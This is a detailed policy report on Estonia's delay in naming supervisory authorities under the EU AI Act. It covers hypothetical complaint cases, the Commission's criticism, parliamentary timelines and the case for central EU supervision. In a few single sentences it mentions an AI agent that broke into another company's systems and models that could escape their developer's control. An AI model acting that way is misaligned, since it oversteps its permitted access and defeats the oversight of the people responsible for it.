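- high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply
- systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions, insofar as they fall under Article 74(6), the paragraph on financial supervision
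- high-risk systems used in the administration of justice

National authorities supervise the exceptions, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS notes in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. They also supervise every system outside the two groups.

Article 75 also distinguishes between providers, which develop a system and put it on the market, and deployers, which use one in their work. The AI Office's exclusive competence covers providers, and extends to a deployer only if it is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. If an Estonian school uses a large developer's chatbot, the AI Office supervises the developer, but only an Estonian authority could supervise the school.

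The AI Office also needs national authorities for some of its work. If a company obstructs an inspection, the national authority must help and, where appropriate, call in the police. The market surveillance authority must assist when the AI Office needs access to a public body's data or AI system, and the AI Office must notify that authority before taking a system off the country's market. The Act sends these requests through an authority that Estonia does not have, though the country's police and ministries could presumably cooperate anyway.

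### Where a complaint can go

The right to complain to a market surveillance authority does not guarantee a decision on the individual case. Under the wording in activeMind.legal's *Article 85*, authorities only have to take complaints into account in their surveillance work. The article does not affect other administrative and judicial remedies.

The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* describes an online form for complaints about systems that the AI Office supervises. People can fill it in in any official EU language, including Estonian. They must give their name and contact details, the country where the incident happened and a detailed description. The AI Office tells them if the complaint is outside its remit. With their consent, it may pass the complaint to the national market surveillance authority or to a body that protects fundamental rights.

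There are two narrower ways to report violations. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for people who work with model developers or with providers that the AI Office supervises. Companies that build on someone else's model can use a separate form if they suspect its developer of breaking the rules for general-purpose models.

Complaints about all other AI systems go to national authorities through national procedures, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. Estonia has no such authority. In April 2026, the European Commission's list of contact points had no entry for Estonia.

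A national authority can also strengthen a complaint about a system that the AI Office supervises by sending the Office a reasoned request through the country's single point of contact. The AI Office must then reply within four months, either confirming that it will act or explaining why it won't. Article 75 sets no such deadline for complaints that people in Estonia submit through the online form.

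### What Estonian regulators can do under other laws

When an organisation's AI processes personal data, the Data Protection Inspectorate (AKI) can investigate under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and order the organisation to stop unlawful processing. The omnibus expressly keeps data protection law in force alongside the AI Act, but AKI cannot enforce the AI Act's own duties, such as the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine.

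In February, a Polish correspondent asked AKI about AI legislation. AKI did not present itself as Estonia's AI regulator in its reply, *Answer to request* (Nigul, 2026). It confirmed that Estonia had not enacted an implementing law and recommended asking the justice ministry about future legislation.

The Estonian government has also proposed a change that could make AKI less useful as a substitute. In its February positions on the EU's digital rules, Riigikantselei wrote that data protection authorities should be able to decline to examine complaints that are not a priority for enforcing data protection law. This could help an overburdened regulator, but complaints that are mainly about AI might be among the first it drops.

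The Consumer Protection and Technical Regulatory Authority (TTJA) can act against traders that mislead consumers and against unsafe goods. Consumer law covers an AI system's false claims about a price or a guarantee. Product safety law is useful mainly for physical dangers, such as a toy that could injure a child, and would help little in the cases below.

### Five invented cases

There seems to be no public record of an Estonian complaint that failed because the country had no supervisory authority. The following cases are hypothetical, and their outcomes are inferences from the law.

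#### A chatbot from a large model developer

A student in Tartu uses a tutoring app that pretends to be a human teacher. The company behind it also developed the underlying model.

The Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Verdict reported when enforcement began that chatbots must disclose that they are not human. The AI Office supervises this provider, and the student can already complain to it in Estonian. The lack of an Estonian authority makes little difference here, except that nobody can send the AI Office a formal request on the student's behalf.

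The company may also have to mark the app's output as AI-generated. Providers whose generators were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, two months earlier than the Commission had proposed.

#### A local firm's unlabelled chatbot

A furniture shop in Tallinn builds a customer-service chatbot on a foreign company's model. The bot calls itself Kati and lets customers think they are writing to an employee.

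The same disclosure rule applies, but an Estonian authority should enforce it because the shop is the chatbot's provider and did not develop the model. If a customer complains to the AI Office, it will probably reply that the case is outside its remit, and it has no Estonian market surveillance authority to pass the case to.

The customer can complain to TTJA if the bot gave false information that affected a purchase, or to AKI if the shop misused personal data. The clearest gap among the five cases arises when the only problem is the missing label. Consumer law may not be enough then, because TTJA would probably have to show that the deception could influence the customer's decision to buy.

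#### An employer that measures emotions

A call centre in Pärnu uses software that rates its employees' moods from their voices, and managers use the ratings in staff reviews.

The Act has banned emotion recognition at work since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. An Estonian authority should enforce the ban against a call centre that uses it, because the call centre is a deployer. Even if the software came from a large model developer, the AI Office could pursue only the developer.

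An employee can complain to AKI today. Employers rarely have valid consent for this kind of monitoring, because staff cannot easily refuse, so AKI may well be able to stop it under the GDPR. The ban also applies directly, so the employee could rely on it in court, for instance to challenge a dismissal based on the ratings, but that would be slower and more expensive than a complaint.

#### An app that makes nude images of real people

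A small company sells an app that turns ordinary photographs into realistic nude images without the consent of the people in them. It built the app on another developer's model.

The ban on such systems took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers systems intended for this purpose and those that lack adequate safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without significant technical changes. This app belongs to the first group. Consent must be explicit and specific to the generation or manipulation, so agreeing to be photographed is not enough.

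A national authority should take the app off the Estonian market. Even if another country's regulator acted first, Estonia would have no authority to restrict the app on its own market.

The ban on use covers deployers that make such images with an AI system. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so the ban would probably not cover someone who makes an image of a classmate at home. The victim can ask the website that hosts the image to remove it, complain to AKI about its publication or sue. If the image shows a child, or if someone uses it for blackmail, the victim should go to the police, who do not need the AI Act to investigate.

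#### A bank's credit scoring

A bank in Estonia refuses a loan because its AI system gave the applicant a low score.

Credit scoring is a high-risk use, but the high-risk duties do not apply to it until 2 December 2027, so credit applicants lose little for now from the lack of an authority. Once the duties apply, the financial supervisor, Finantsinspektsioon, should enforce them unless Estonia chooses another body.

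Some systems may never have to comply, because the final omnibus kept the exemption for older systems whose design does not change significantly. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, warned that a hiring system marketed before December 2027 could remain exempt indefinitely. The same reasoning applies to credit scoring, but banks update their scoring models fairly often, and it is not clear which updates would count as a significant change.

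Under the GDPR, the applicant can already contest a decision the bank made by purely automated means and ask for a person to review it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The applicant can take a dispute over these rights to AKI.

### Whether anyone can impose a fine

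The AI Office does not need an Estonian law to fine the companies it supervises. The omnibus lets it directly impose fines up to the Act's maximums, as well as daily penalties on a company that refuses an inspection or ignores an order. In the invented cases, only the provider of the tutoring app clearly falls under its supervision.

An Estonian regulator almost certainly cannot impose a fine under the AI Act, because Estonia has not adopted the national penalty rules that Article 99 requires. According to recital 151 of the GDPR, Estonia's legal system also does not allow the usual kind of administrative fine, so AKI imposes data protection fines through misdemeanour proceedings. If Estonia uses the same method for AI, its law will have to define the offences and name the body that handles them.

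A later Estonian law probably could not punish earlier breaches, even if companies already know what the Act forbids and how large the fines can be. Criminal and misdemeanour law generally requires that a penalty exist when someone commits the offence. The call centre in Pärnu may therefore never pay a fine under the AI Act for what it does before the Estonian law takes effect, although a new authority could order it to stop.

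The penalty rules may also take time to agree. Estonia had a long dispute in competition law, where an EU directive was due to be implemented in 2021, over the same choice between fines imposed by administrative courts and misdemeanour proceedings. According to ERR News' *Estonia's competition law reform stalls as minister urges major U-turn*, a bill for the administrative court option stalled in 2024 after its first reading. Pakosta, who had become justice minister that summer, preferred misdemeanour proceedings, arguing that a new court procedure would duplicate an existing one. There is no direct evidence that this disagreement has delayed the AI law.

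Estonia also has no authority to issue corrective orders under the AI Act, which may matter more in the first year than the absence of fines. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that corrective orders would probably outnumber large fines, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more.

### Companies that need help from an authority

The omnibus found that late national frameworks burdened companies in the EU as a whole, but no figures for Estonian companies seem to be public.

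The Act allows a national authority to give companies guidance but does not require it to. Estonian companies can use the Commission's guidelines on the transparency duties and a voluntary code on marking AI-generated content, which the law firm Cobalt lists in *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Verdict reported that more than 180 organisations had committed to the code when enforcement began. These documents cover general questions, but a company with an unusual product has no Estonian authority under the Act to ask about it.

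Estonia has until 2 August 2027 to get its test environment running. It could set one up jointly with other states, but its own competent authorities would have to take part. The AI Office may open an EU-level environment with priority access for smaller companies, but only for the systems it supervises. An Estonian start-up that builds on another company's model would usually not qualify. Lithuania has already launched pilots, according to the Future of Life Institute, so companies there may get practical experience earlier.

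Companies that want to test a high-risk system on real users outside such an environment face a more immediate problem. Article 60 requires them to submit a plan to the market surveillance authority of the country where the test takes place. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the test counts as approved unless national law rules this out, but Estonia has no authority to receive the plan.

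The lack of a notifying authority probably matters less to developers than to Estonian testing companies. A developer that needs an outside assessment can choose an approved organisation in another member state, and the high-risk duties are at least a year away. An Estonian organisation that wants approval to assess biometric AI has no authority to apply to.

The omnibus partly fills the gap for AI in regulated products. Where a product law allows a single application covering both that law and the AI Act, the existing notifying authority for those products handles it unless the state chooses another. Organisations already approved under the product laws must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

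## The Commission's criticism in November 2026 and Estonia's reply

The criticism became public through two short articles by Estonia's public broadcaster, one in Estonian on 18 November 2026 and an English version the next day. According to ERR's *Euroopa Komisjon nõuab Eestilt kiiret tehisaru järelevalveraamistikku*, the Estonian article, the Commission reproached Estonia for its delay in implementing the AI Act at national level and demanded that it quickly create a supervision framework. Most of the rest is background on the Act and the reply of Liisa Pakosta, the responsible minister. Pakosta made five points:

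- The necessary changes were in preparation.
- The decisions could come at the beginning of the next Riigikogu's term.
- The delay was partly due to the EU amending its whole package of AI law in the meantime.
- Estonia was looking for a way to solve the supervision problem together with other member states.
- Central supervision at EU level would be the best solution.

In the remarks that ERR published, Pakosta did not name an authority or give a date for a bill.

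The two versions differ slightly on who had been leading the effort at EU level. ERR News credits Estonia and the Finnish prime minister, while the Estonian wording, "Eesti ja Soome peaminister", more naturally means the prime ministers of both countries. ERR gave no example of what they had done, though the EU's 27 leaders had held their first joint meeting on AI in Dublin on 13 November, five days before the first article.

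### What form the criticism took

It is not clear what the Commission sent or said. ERR did not quote an official, cite a document or say when the Commission made the criticism, and no Commission text seems to be public. The criticism may have come in a letter to the ministry, an answer to a journalist or a remark at a meeting.

ERR did not mention an infringement procedure either. The Commission opens one by sending a letter of formal notice, which is fairly easy to recognise. The letter it sent Estonia on 14 July, about directives that Estonia had not fully written into national law, has case numbers and is addressed to the foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna (European Commission, 2026).

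In a similar case in April 2024, the Commission sent Estonia a formal notice for failing to appoint a digital services coordinator, the national authority required by the EU's Digital Services Act. Postimees' *Euroopa Komisjoni aprilli rikkumisotsustest kaks puudutavad Eestit*, a newspaper report from the time, called it an infringement decision in the headline and noted that Estonia had two months to respond. ERR's articles of November 2026 contain no case number, response deadline or mention of a legal step. The 2026 criticism was therefore probably less formal, although short news items can omit such details.

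### The sixteen late states

Estonia was far from alone. On 9 November the news outlet Politico reported that 16 of the 27 member states were late in designating an authority. The Greek site ot.gr and the Armenian site mitk.am both carried accounts of the article, and their figures agree:

- Six states had not chosen an authority: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia.
- Ten had made only a provisional decision, which still needed formal adoption.

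The Commission confirmed this to Politico. The figure must refer to states that were still late in November, since only Denmark and Lithuania had legally designated their authorities on time.

By subtraction, 11 states had presumably completed the process by November, while the Commission's list had eight contact points in March. The two figures measure slightly different things, but progress appears to have been slow.

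Neither account names the ten states with provisional decisions, but Estonia is very likely one of them. It is not among the six, and the Commission would have had no reason to criticise it nine days later if it had formally designated its authorities.

This would mean that Estonia had made at least a provisional choice. That is puzzling, because in June the Future of Life Institute still listed Estonia among the states that had not designated an authority, and Pakosta did not mention a choice in November. Perhaps the ministry told the Commission over the summer which body it had in mind but did not announce it in Estonia.

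The categories may also be rough. The Slovak news agency TASR reported in *Vláda* that Slovakia's government approved a bill on 26 August making its investment ministry the general market surveillance authority and single point of contact. That looks very much like a provisional choice awaiting adoption, yet Slovakia was among the six states listed as having none. The Commission may count only what governments have notified to it, so a bill in a national parliament would not be enough. Estonia's place outside the six is therefore weak evidence that it was further along than Slovakia. The Estonian ministry could clear this up by naming the authority, if it has chosen one.

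Politico also obtained a letter in which Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to start formal proceedings against states that had not met their obligations under the AI Act. Lagodinsky said governments should stop blaming the EU for falling behind in the AI race while they missed their own deadlines. As a second example of national delay, the article reported that the EU had twice postponed a deadline in a €30 billion programme for seven AI computing centres, most recently to let governments finish their budget procedures and submit funding commitments.

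The accounts of the letter do not single out Estonia or report a reply from the Commission. The criticism of Estonia became public nine days after Politico's article, so Lagodinsky's request may have contributed to it, but no public evidence connects the two. The Commission may also have complained to other late states, and ERR, as an Estonian broadcaster, would naturally report only the part about Estonia.

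### When Estonia could have a law

During the summer, the ministry had already linked the choice of authorities to a vote in parliament. In August, ERR News' *Estonia to adopt new EU transparency rules on AI and 'deepfakes'* reported that the government could formally assign supervision and penalties only once the Riigikogu had passed domestic legislation. In the same article, the justice ministry welcomed the new transparency duties and its adviser Aivar Pau explained them, but nobody in Estonia could yet enforce them.

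In her November answer, Pakosta added a rough date. Estonia holds parliamentary elections every four years on the first Sunday of March, so the next election is on 7 March 2027. The official results can take some weeks to be announced, and the new Riigikogu meets within ten days of the announcement. After the 2023 election, it first met on 10 April, and a new government took office a week later.

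If 2027 goes the same way and a finished bill is waiting for the new government, the Riigikogu could receive it in late April. That would leave seven or eight weeks for three readings before the spring session ends on 17 June. The president has 14 days to sign a law, and it normally takes effect on the tenth day after publication. The earliest realistic date for the law to take effect is therefore early July 2027, 23 months after the deadline.

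| Date | Event | Months since 2 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2026 | ERR reports the Commission's criticism | 15 |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on "nudification" systems applies | 16 |
| 7 March 2027 | Riigikogu election | 19 |
| Early July 2027 | Earliest realistic start of an Estonian law | 23 |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for national test environments | 24 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to stand-alone systems | 28 |

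A July start would require short coalition talks, a new minister willing to adopt a predecessor's bill and no serious dispute over fines. The last condition may not hold, because Estonia's competition law reform stalled over how to impose fines. If the Riigikogu does not finish before the summer, it would resume on 13 September, and the law would probably take effect between November 2027 and January 2028, 27 to 29 months after the deadline and around the time the high-risk rules begin to apply. Estonia's authority would then have little or no time to recruit and train staff before its most demanding work started, whereas the original timetable allowed a year.

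Even the July date leaves less than a month before the test environment must be running. The ban on "nudification" systems already applies. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported that the Commission's draft guidelines on the ban were open for comment until 8 January 2027, two months before Estonia votes.

Pakosta said only that the decisions "could" come early in the next term. As a minister, she cannot make commitments for the next parliament or for a government that may not include her.

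#### Whether the law had to wait for the election

When ERR published Pakosta's reply, the Riigikogu had about four weeks left in its autumn session. It was due to return on 11 January, eight weeks before the election. Bills lapse if the Riigikogu does not pass them by the end of its term, so a ministry has little reason to submit one that is unlikely to pass. But these twelve weeks might have been enough for a bill that was already finished and uncontroversial.

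Another ministry still planned to use this time. According to UA.News' *Estonia criticizes bill on registering AI agents*, a summary of an ERR report, amendments on AI agents were due to go to the Riigikogu in early November. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on their own, such as helping with a tax return. The economy and industry minister, Liina Vahtras, defended the amendments, which would let people register a code that distinguishes an agent's actions from their own.

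That bill also shows the risk of hurrying. By the deadline, the State Chancellery had approved it but no ministry had. Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital state, sent 11 pages of comments and warned that the bill could be dangerous in its current form. An AI supervision law would raise different issues, but several ministries and regulators would also have to agree to it.

The parliamentary calendar therefore left Estonia time to act before the election, but the justice ministry apparently had no bill ready. Without one, it was realistic to expect that the matter would fall to the next Riigikogu. Pakosta's statement that changes were in preparation is hard to check because there seems to be no public draft. In February, a government memorandum had implied that drafting had not begun. The ministry may well have started since then, but if so, it has not shown the result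 to the companies that will have to deal with the new authority.

The government could also still announce a provisional choice without the Riigikogu, as Latvia, Slovenia and Spain in effect did in 2025.

### How much of the delay the amendments explain

Pakosta blamed the AI omnibus for only part of the delay. That partial blame is fair because the omnibus, now Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, changed the work of national authorities by moving responsibility for many systems to the AI Office.

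A ministry drafting a law in early 2026 could not know exactly how many systems would be left to its own authority, which affects how many officials the authority needs. In Slovakia, another small country, the bill would create 68 public-sector jobs and cost €8.24 million in 2027, although these figures also cover enforcing two EU data laws.

The dates limit how far this explanation goes. By 18 November 2026, Estonia was about fifteen and a half months late:

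- About three and a half months had passed before the Commission proposed the omnibus on 19 November 2025.
- Another eight months passed between the proposal and the publication of the final regulation on 24 July 2026.
- Almost four months had passed since publication.

The negotiations account for only about half of the delay, even if the ministry could do nothing useful while they lasted. The period of real uncertainty was shorter, because negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May (Vasermane, 2026, *ettevõtted peavad valmistuma tehisarumääruseks*, an opinion piece for ERR), before the Council gave its final approval on 29 June (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). The time from the proposal to the political agreement was about five and a half months, or just over a third of the delay.

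Slovakia was also late and faced the same amendments, but its government approved a bill about a month after the omnibus was published. The bill does not repeat duties already in the EU regulations and mainly sets out who supervises what, how inspections work and what the penalties are. To save money, the government also dropped a plan for a new digital agency and gave the work to an existing ministry. Slovak officials presumably drafted much of the bill during the negotiations, which Estonia could have done too. Slovakia still had no formally designated authority in November, but its bill is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

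The amendments also cannot explain any further delay, because the text has been final since July 2026. If Estonia's law takes effect in July 2027, that will be a year later.

Pakosta's preference for central supervision departs from the February position that Riigikantselei sent to the Riigikogu, which would have limited the AI Office to cross-border and systemic risks.

### Reactions in Estonia

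Estonia's opposition parties, business associations and regulators do not seem to have reacted publicly to the criticism. Two earlier comments suggest how people who work with the rules saw the delays.

In October, Andres Ojaver, a data privacy consultant at the law firm Hedman and lecturer at Tallinn University of Technology, spoke at a conference of public-sector IT managers in Baku. According to Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026), he said that the EU's regulatory system was far from complete and that member states were still setting up their market surveillance authorities. He blamed the postponement of the high-risk rules on unready infrastructure and slow work on standards, and apparently did not single out Estonia.

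In a piece about companies published in June, Vasermane named uncertainty over the timetable and the lack of detailed guidance among the biggest challenges. But she argued that the Act's main requirements were already clear and that nobody should use a longer deadline as an excuse to put off preparing.

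## The proposal for one EU supervisor instead of national ones

In her published remarks, Pakosta did not say who would carry out the central supervision she prefers, which AI systems it would cover or whether Estonia would still need its own authority.

### What Pakosta proposed

The reports of her remarks allow three interpretations:

- **A new EU authority.** ERR opens its article with Pakosta's view that the EU should create a central supervisory authority for AI.
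- **A larger AI Office.** Further on, the article has her calling only for central supervision in the EU, which the Commission's existing office could provide.
- **Supervision shared between states.** Pakosta also said that Estonia was looking for a solution together with other member states.

Read most literally, the sentence refers to a new authority, but the broadcaster was paraphrasing. Estonia does not seem to have published a paper on the idea.

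Pakosta's other statements from 2026 do not settle the matter. In an October interview, reported in ERR News' *Justice minister*, she compared AI with nuclear energy and called for international rules. Her priorities were treating the worst harms from AI as crimes against humanity, having open-source options for important systems, and making large systems include small languages. They did not include an EU supervisor for the AI Act.

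In July, Pakosta argued in *AI agent accountability needs to be clear out of the gate* that it was unrealistic to think anyone could ever oversee every AI agent. She wanted a legal framework that would make clear on whose behalf an agent acts. The difficulty of overseeing every agent would apply to an EU supervisor as much as to an Estonian one.

On 1 December, two weeks after ERR's report, EU ministers discussed AI safety in Brussels. According to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, Pakosta spoke about the need for a global understanding of risks such as AI-enabled propaganda and autonomous weapons. The UA.News article does not mention her raising central supervision.

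### What the two prime ministers did

When Pakosta spoke of leadership on the issue at EU level, she was probably referring to a letter from Finland and Estonia that Politico obtained just before the EU leaders' meeting in Dublin on 13 November. A joint letter also suggests she meant both countries' prime ministers.

The Romanian news site Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* lists what the two countries wanted:

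- EU-level arrangements for responding to serious AI incidents
- an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models and their risks
- investment in advanced European models

None of this would replace a national market surveillance authority. An incident-response team might deal with an AI agent that breaks into another company's systems, as happened last summer, but it would not check whether a shop in Tallinn labels its chatbot. In a related proposal in October, Hungary called for an EU-wide network of national contact points for cases where a developer loses control of a model, which would still require an office in each country.

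Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, came closer to Pakosta's theme when he told a digital summit in Tallinn on 5 November that rules for keeping AI under human control should not stop at national borders, according to ERR News' *Estonian PM*. He was talking about international cooperation, and he invited more countries to join the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is a separate initiative. Its signatories include the Norwegian, Finnish and Estonian prime ministers and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. They want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. The institution would focus on the most powerful models and have no role in enforcing the AI Act.

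EU leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027 in Alden Biesen, Belgium, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. The meeting, a month before Estonia's election, would be an obvious occasion for the country to present a proposal.

### Whether this fits Estonia's February position

The positions the Estonian government approved on 12 February 2026 are more cautious than Pakosta's remarks. The government accepted a wider role for the AI Office only for cross-border and systemic risks. It also said the Office's work should not duplicate or hinder national supervision.

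The two are consistent if Pakosta wants central supervision only for AI that operates across borders or poses systemic risks. Estonia would then still need an authority for all other AI, so her proposal would not address the Commission's criticism.

If she wants one EU body to do all the supervision, her proposal would answer the criticism, at least for the future, because there would be no national supervision left to duplicate. But it would contradict the government's February position that states should keep the supervision they could reasonably do themselves.

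The government may also have changed its mind. It had nine more months' experience of how hard it was to set up an authority, and small states have good reasons to want help. But it does not seem to have published a revised position, and in June it supported the whole omnibus, including its division of supervision. Pakosta may have been giving her own view, since the Commission has not proposed anything that would require the government to take a position.

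### How far other governments were willing to go

The omnibus negotiations on Article 75 give some idea of how other states might respond, because they had just dealt with this question. The Commission had proposed that the AI Office alone supervise AI systems whose provider also develops the underlying model, with only one exception, for products covered by EU safety laws.

The final text has three more, including one for certain police, border and financial systems. The negotiators therefore accepted more central supervision than the original Act provided for, but less than the Commission wanted. Estonia's February position was close to this result.

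A proposal to centralise all supervision would reopen negotiations on these exceptions a few months after the Parliament and the Council agreed on them. Governments that have already paid for a national authority would also have little reason to give it up.

### The arguments for and against

#### Scarce experts

Article 70 requires the same expertise of every member state, regardless of its size. The best argument for Pakosta's proposal is probably that a central supervisor could examine a product once for the whole EU, so that 27 countries wouldn't each have to look for people who can do it.

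The AI Act already offers some help, however. Under Article 69, states can call on a scientific panel of independent experts, possibly for a fee. Article 84 requires the Commission to designate testing facilities, which can also give national authorities technical advice. Estonia could therefore have a fairly small authority that handles complaints and gets outside help with difficult technical questions. It would still need permanent staff who understand AI well enough to know what to ask. The shortage of experts is a good reason to share laboratories and specialists, but not necessarily to have Brussels take every decision.

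#### Uniform decisions and one contact for companies

Mondaq's *Zooming In On AI*, a legal guide to enforcement, warns that differences in national expertise may lead to inconsistent enforcement, and that companies will be burdened by dealing with several authorities. A company in Tallinn that sells recruitment software in eight countries could face questions from eight authorities, or more if any of those countries divides the work among several regulators.

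The Act deals with part of this problem. If one country restricts a system and another objects in time, the Commission decides whether the restriction was justified. It has six months, or 60 days for cases about banned practices. But this procedure only starts when an authority acts, so it doesn't cover countries whose authority is too lenient or that have no authority.

Poland is creating a new commission as its only market surveillance authority, according to interface's *Building a centralised national AI authority*. Companies there will deal with one office, and Estonia could copy this without any change to EU law. Unlike a central EU supervisor, though, a single Estonian authority would not help the Tallinn company with its other seven markets.

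#### Language and local knowledge

People can already complain to the AI Office in Estonian, but investigating a complaint is harder. If a call centre in Pärnu uses AI to rate its employees' moods, someone has to interview the staff, read internal messages and understand how Estonian employers use performance reviews. Translation software can help with the documents, but an inspector who arrives unannounced needs to speak Estonian.

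Pakosta herself has warned that the Estonian language and culture could disappear if large AI systems do not include them. A supervisor with few Estonian speakers might not notice when a system works worse in Estonian than in English.

#### Existing regulators

Many AI cases also involve other laws. The call centre, for example, may be breaking both the AI Act and data protection law. If Estonia made the Data Protection Inspectorate (AKI) responsible for such cases, one regulator could handle both breaches. With a central AI supervisor, the company would still have two regulators, with AKI investigating its use of personal data and officials in Brussels investigating the AI system.

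The same applies to a bank's credit scoring, where the financial supervisor already knows the bank and its lending. Centralisation simplifies supervision for a company that sells one AI product in many countries, but it could complicate supervision for an organisation that uses AI in one country.

#### Police, borders and courts

There is a reasonable case for outside supervision. The Act requires whoever supervises high-risk AI in policing to be completely independent, and an EU body would be more independent of Estonia's interior ministry than any office in Tallinn.

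A single EU supervisor would need access to sensitive police data, which governments are reluctant to give the EU, as the exceptions in Article 75 suggest. The AI Act does not cover national security, which the EU treaties leave to the member states. Central supervision is therefore least realistic in policing and security.

#### National sovereignty

In October, Pakosta described sovereignty mainly in terms of dependence on foreign technology. She did not want to build the Estonian state on AI that a supplier outside the EU could withdraw or make a hundred times more expensive. An EU supervisor fits this concern quite well, because a large American or Chinese developer has more reason to heed a supervisor for the whole EU market than one for Estonia alone.

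The EU is also better able to withstand political pressure. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that US President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under another digital law. Estonia alone would find such a reaction much harder to face.

The AI Office already supervises the large model developers. Full centralisation would extend EU supervision to Estonian organisations that use AI, including schools, local governments and ministries. An EU body could then order an Estonian ministry to stop using a system, and a future government may see that as a loss of sovereignty.

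The case for central supervision is strongest for products that large developers sell across the EU, most of which the AI Office already supervises. Organisations that use AI locally make up a large part of what Estonia has left unsupervised, and the case for supervising them centrally is weakest.

### Whether the AI Office could do it

The AI Office would need many more people. It has about 145 employees in total, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish report from August 2026. If each of the 27 member states had a single authority with only ten employees, those authorities would employ 270 people, almost twice as many.

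Unit A3, which oversees the most powerful models, is one of six in the Office. It had 37 officials when its enforcement powers began in August, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. They examine how companies assess and reduce the risk that a model will, for example, help someone carry out a biological attack or escape its developer's control. Dagens PS reported that the unit had about 35 people and that the work would probably require more than 150.

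The other units, which have a little over 100 people in total, do the rest of the Office's work. Since the omnibus, this has included supervising the AI systems that Article 75 assigns to the Office.

Recruitment has been slow, largely because AI companies pay more than the EU. Unit A3 had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, and Lucilla Sioli, the head of the whole AI Office, ran it in the meantime. Estonia would also struggle to compete with private employers, but EU salaries are higher than those of most Estonian officials, so a central body might find it easier than an Estonian authority to hire Estonian experts.

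Even with more staff, the Office would have to choose its cases. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI risk organisation, told Soares that regulators should focus on the few companies that develop the most capable models. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned against devoting all of the Commission's supervisory resources to cybersecurity and loss of control. Despite their different emphases, neither would probably prioritise an unlabelled chatbot in a furniture shop.

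Mondaq also objects that the AI Office's dual role could affect its impartiality, since the Office both enforces the rules and promotes the development and use of AI in Europe. The Office is also part of the Commission, which has its own political priorities. A separate EU authority could be more independent, but it would take longer to set up.

### How the EU supervises banks and online platforms

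The EU already has central supervisors in other fields, and they are the best guide to what one for AI might look like.

| Field | What the EU supervises | What national authorities do |
|---|---|---|
| Banks in the euro area | More than 100 significant banks | Supervise roughly 2,000 smaller banks and help with the large ones |
| Online platforms | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Supervise the other services and handle complaints |
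| Money laundering, from 2028 | Up to 40 high-risk financial firms that operate across borders | Supervise the other firms |
| AI, since the omnibus | General-purpose models and the two groups of systems in Article 75 | Supervise all other systems |

#### Banks

The European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the euro area's most important banks since November 2014. Banks normally qualify if they have more than €30 billion in assets, but the ECB also supervises the largest banks in each country, even if they have less. It therefore supervises the Estonian subsidiaries of Swedbank and SEB. The ECB charges banks a fee to pay for this work.

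Staff from the ECB and the national supervisors form a joint team for each large bank. Estonia's financial supervisor, Finantsinspektsioon, contributes people who know the local market and language, while the ECB provides specialists and takes the main decisions. The ECB can also take over supervision of a smaller bank if necessary.

Similar joint teams could work well for AI, because they would deal with both the shortage of experts and the need for local knowledge. But a joint team needs staff from a national authority, so Estonia would still have to set up an authority.

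Banks are also easier than AI systems to divide between EU and national supervisors. There are a few thousand banks, all with licences and published accounts, and the failure of a large one can endanger a whole economy. AI systems are far more numerous, and most need no licence. A small company can also cause serious harm with one, for example with an app that makes nude images of real people.

#### Online platforms

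Under the Digital Services Act, only the Commission enforces the special duties of very large platforms, such as assessing and reducing risks to society. It shares enforcement of their other duties with the country where each platform has its main EU establishment. National authorities supervise smaller services. Each state must also name a digital services coordinator, which receives complaints from users and passes them to the country responsible.

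The AI Act has moved towards this model since the omnibus. But Estonia's experience with the platform law suggests that a central supervisor might not remove the need for national authorities. Although the Commission supervised the largest platforms itself, it still opened a case in 2024 over Estonia's missing coordinator.

All of these arrangements still need a national authority. They are better evidence for the February position, in which the EU would handle cross-border and systemic risks, than for a single supervisor for everything.

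### What would have to change

The AI Act refers to national authorities throughout, so a full transfer would require more than a new version of Article 75. Lawmakers would have to change at least:

- Article 70, which obliges each state to have authorities
- Article 74, which gives product inspectors, financial supervisors and data protection authorities their roles
- Articles 77, 79 and 85, on access to documents, dangerous systems and complaints
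- Article 99, which leaves the penalty rules to the states
- the rules on test environments and on approving the organisations that assess high-risk systems

They would also need to decide how an EU body would inspect premises in Estonia, whether it could fine Estonian public bodies and who would pay for it.

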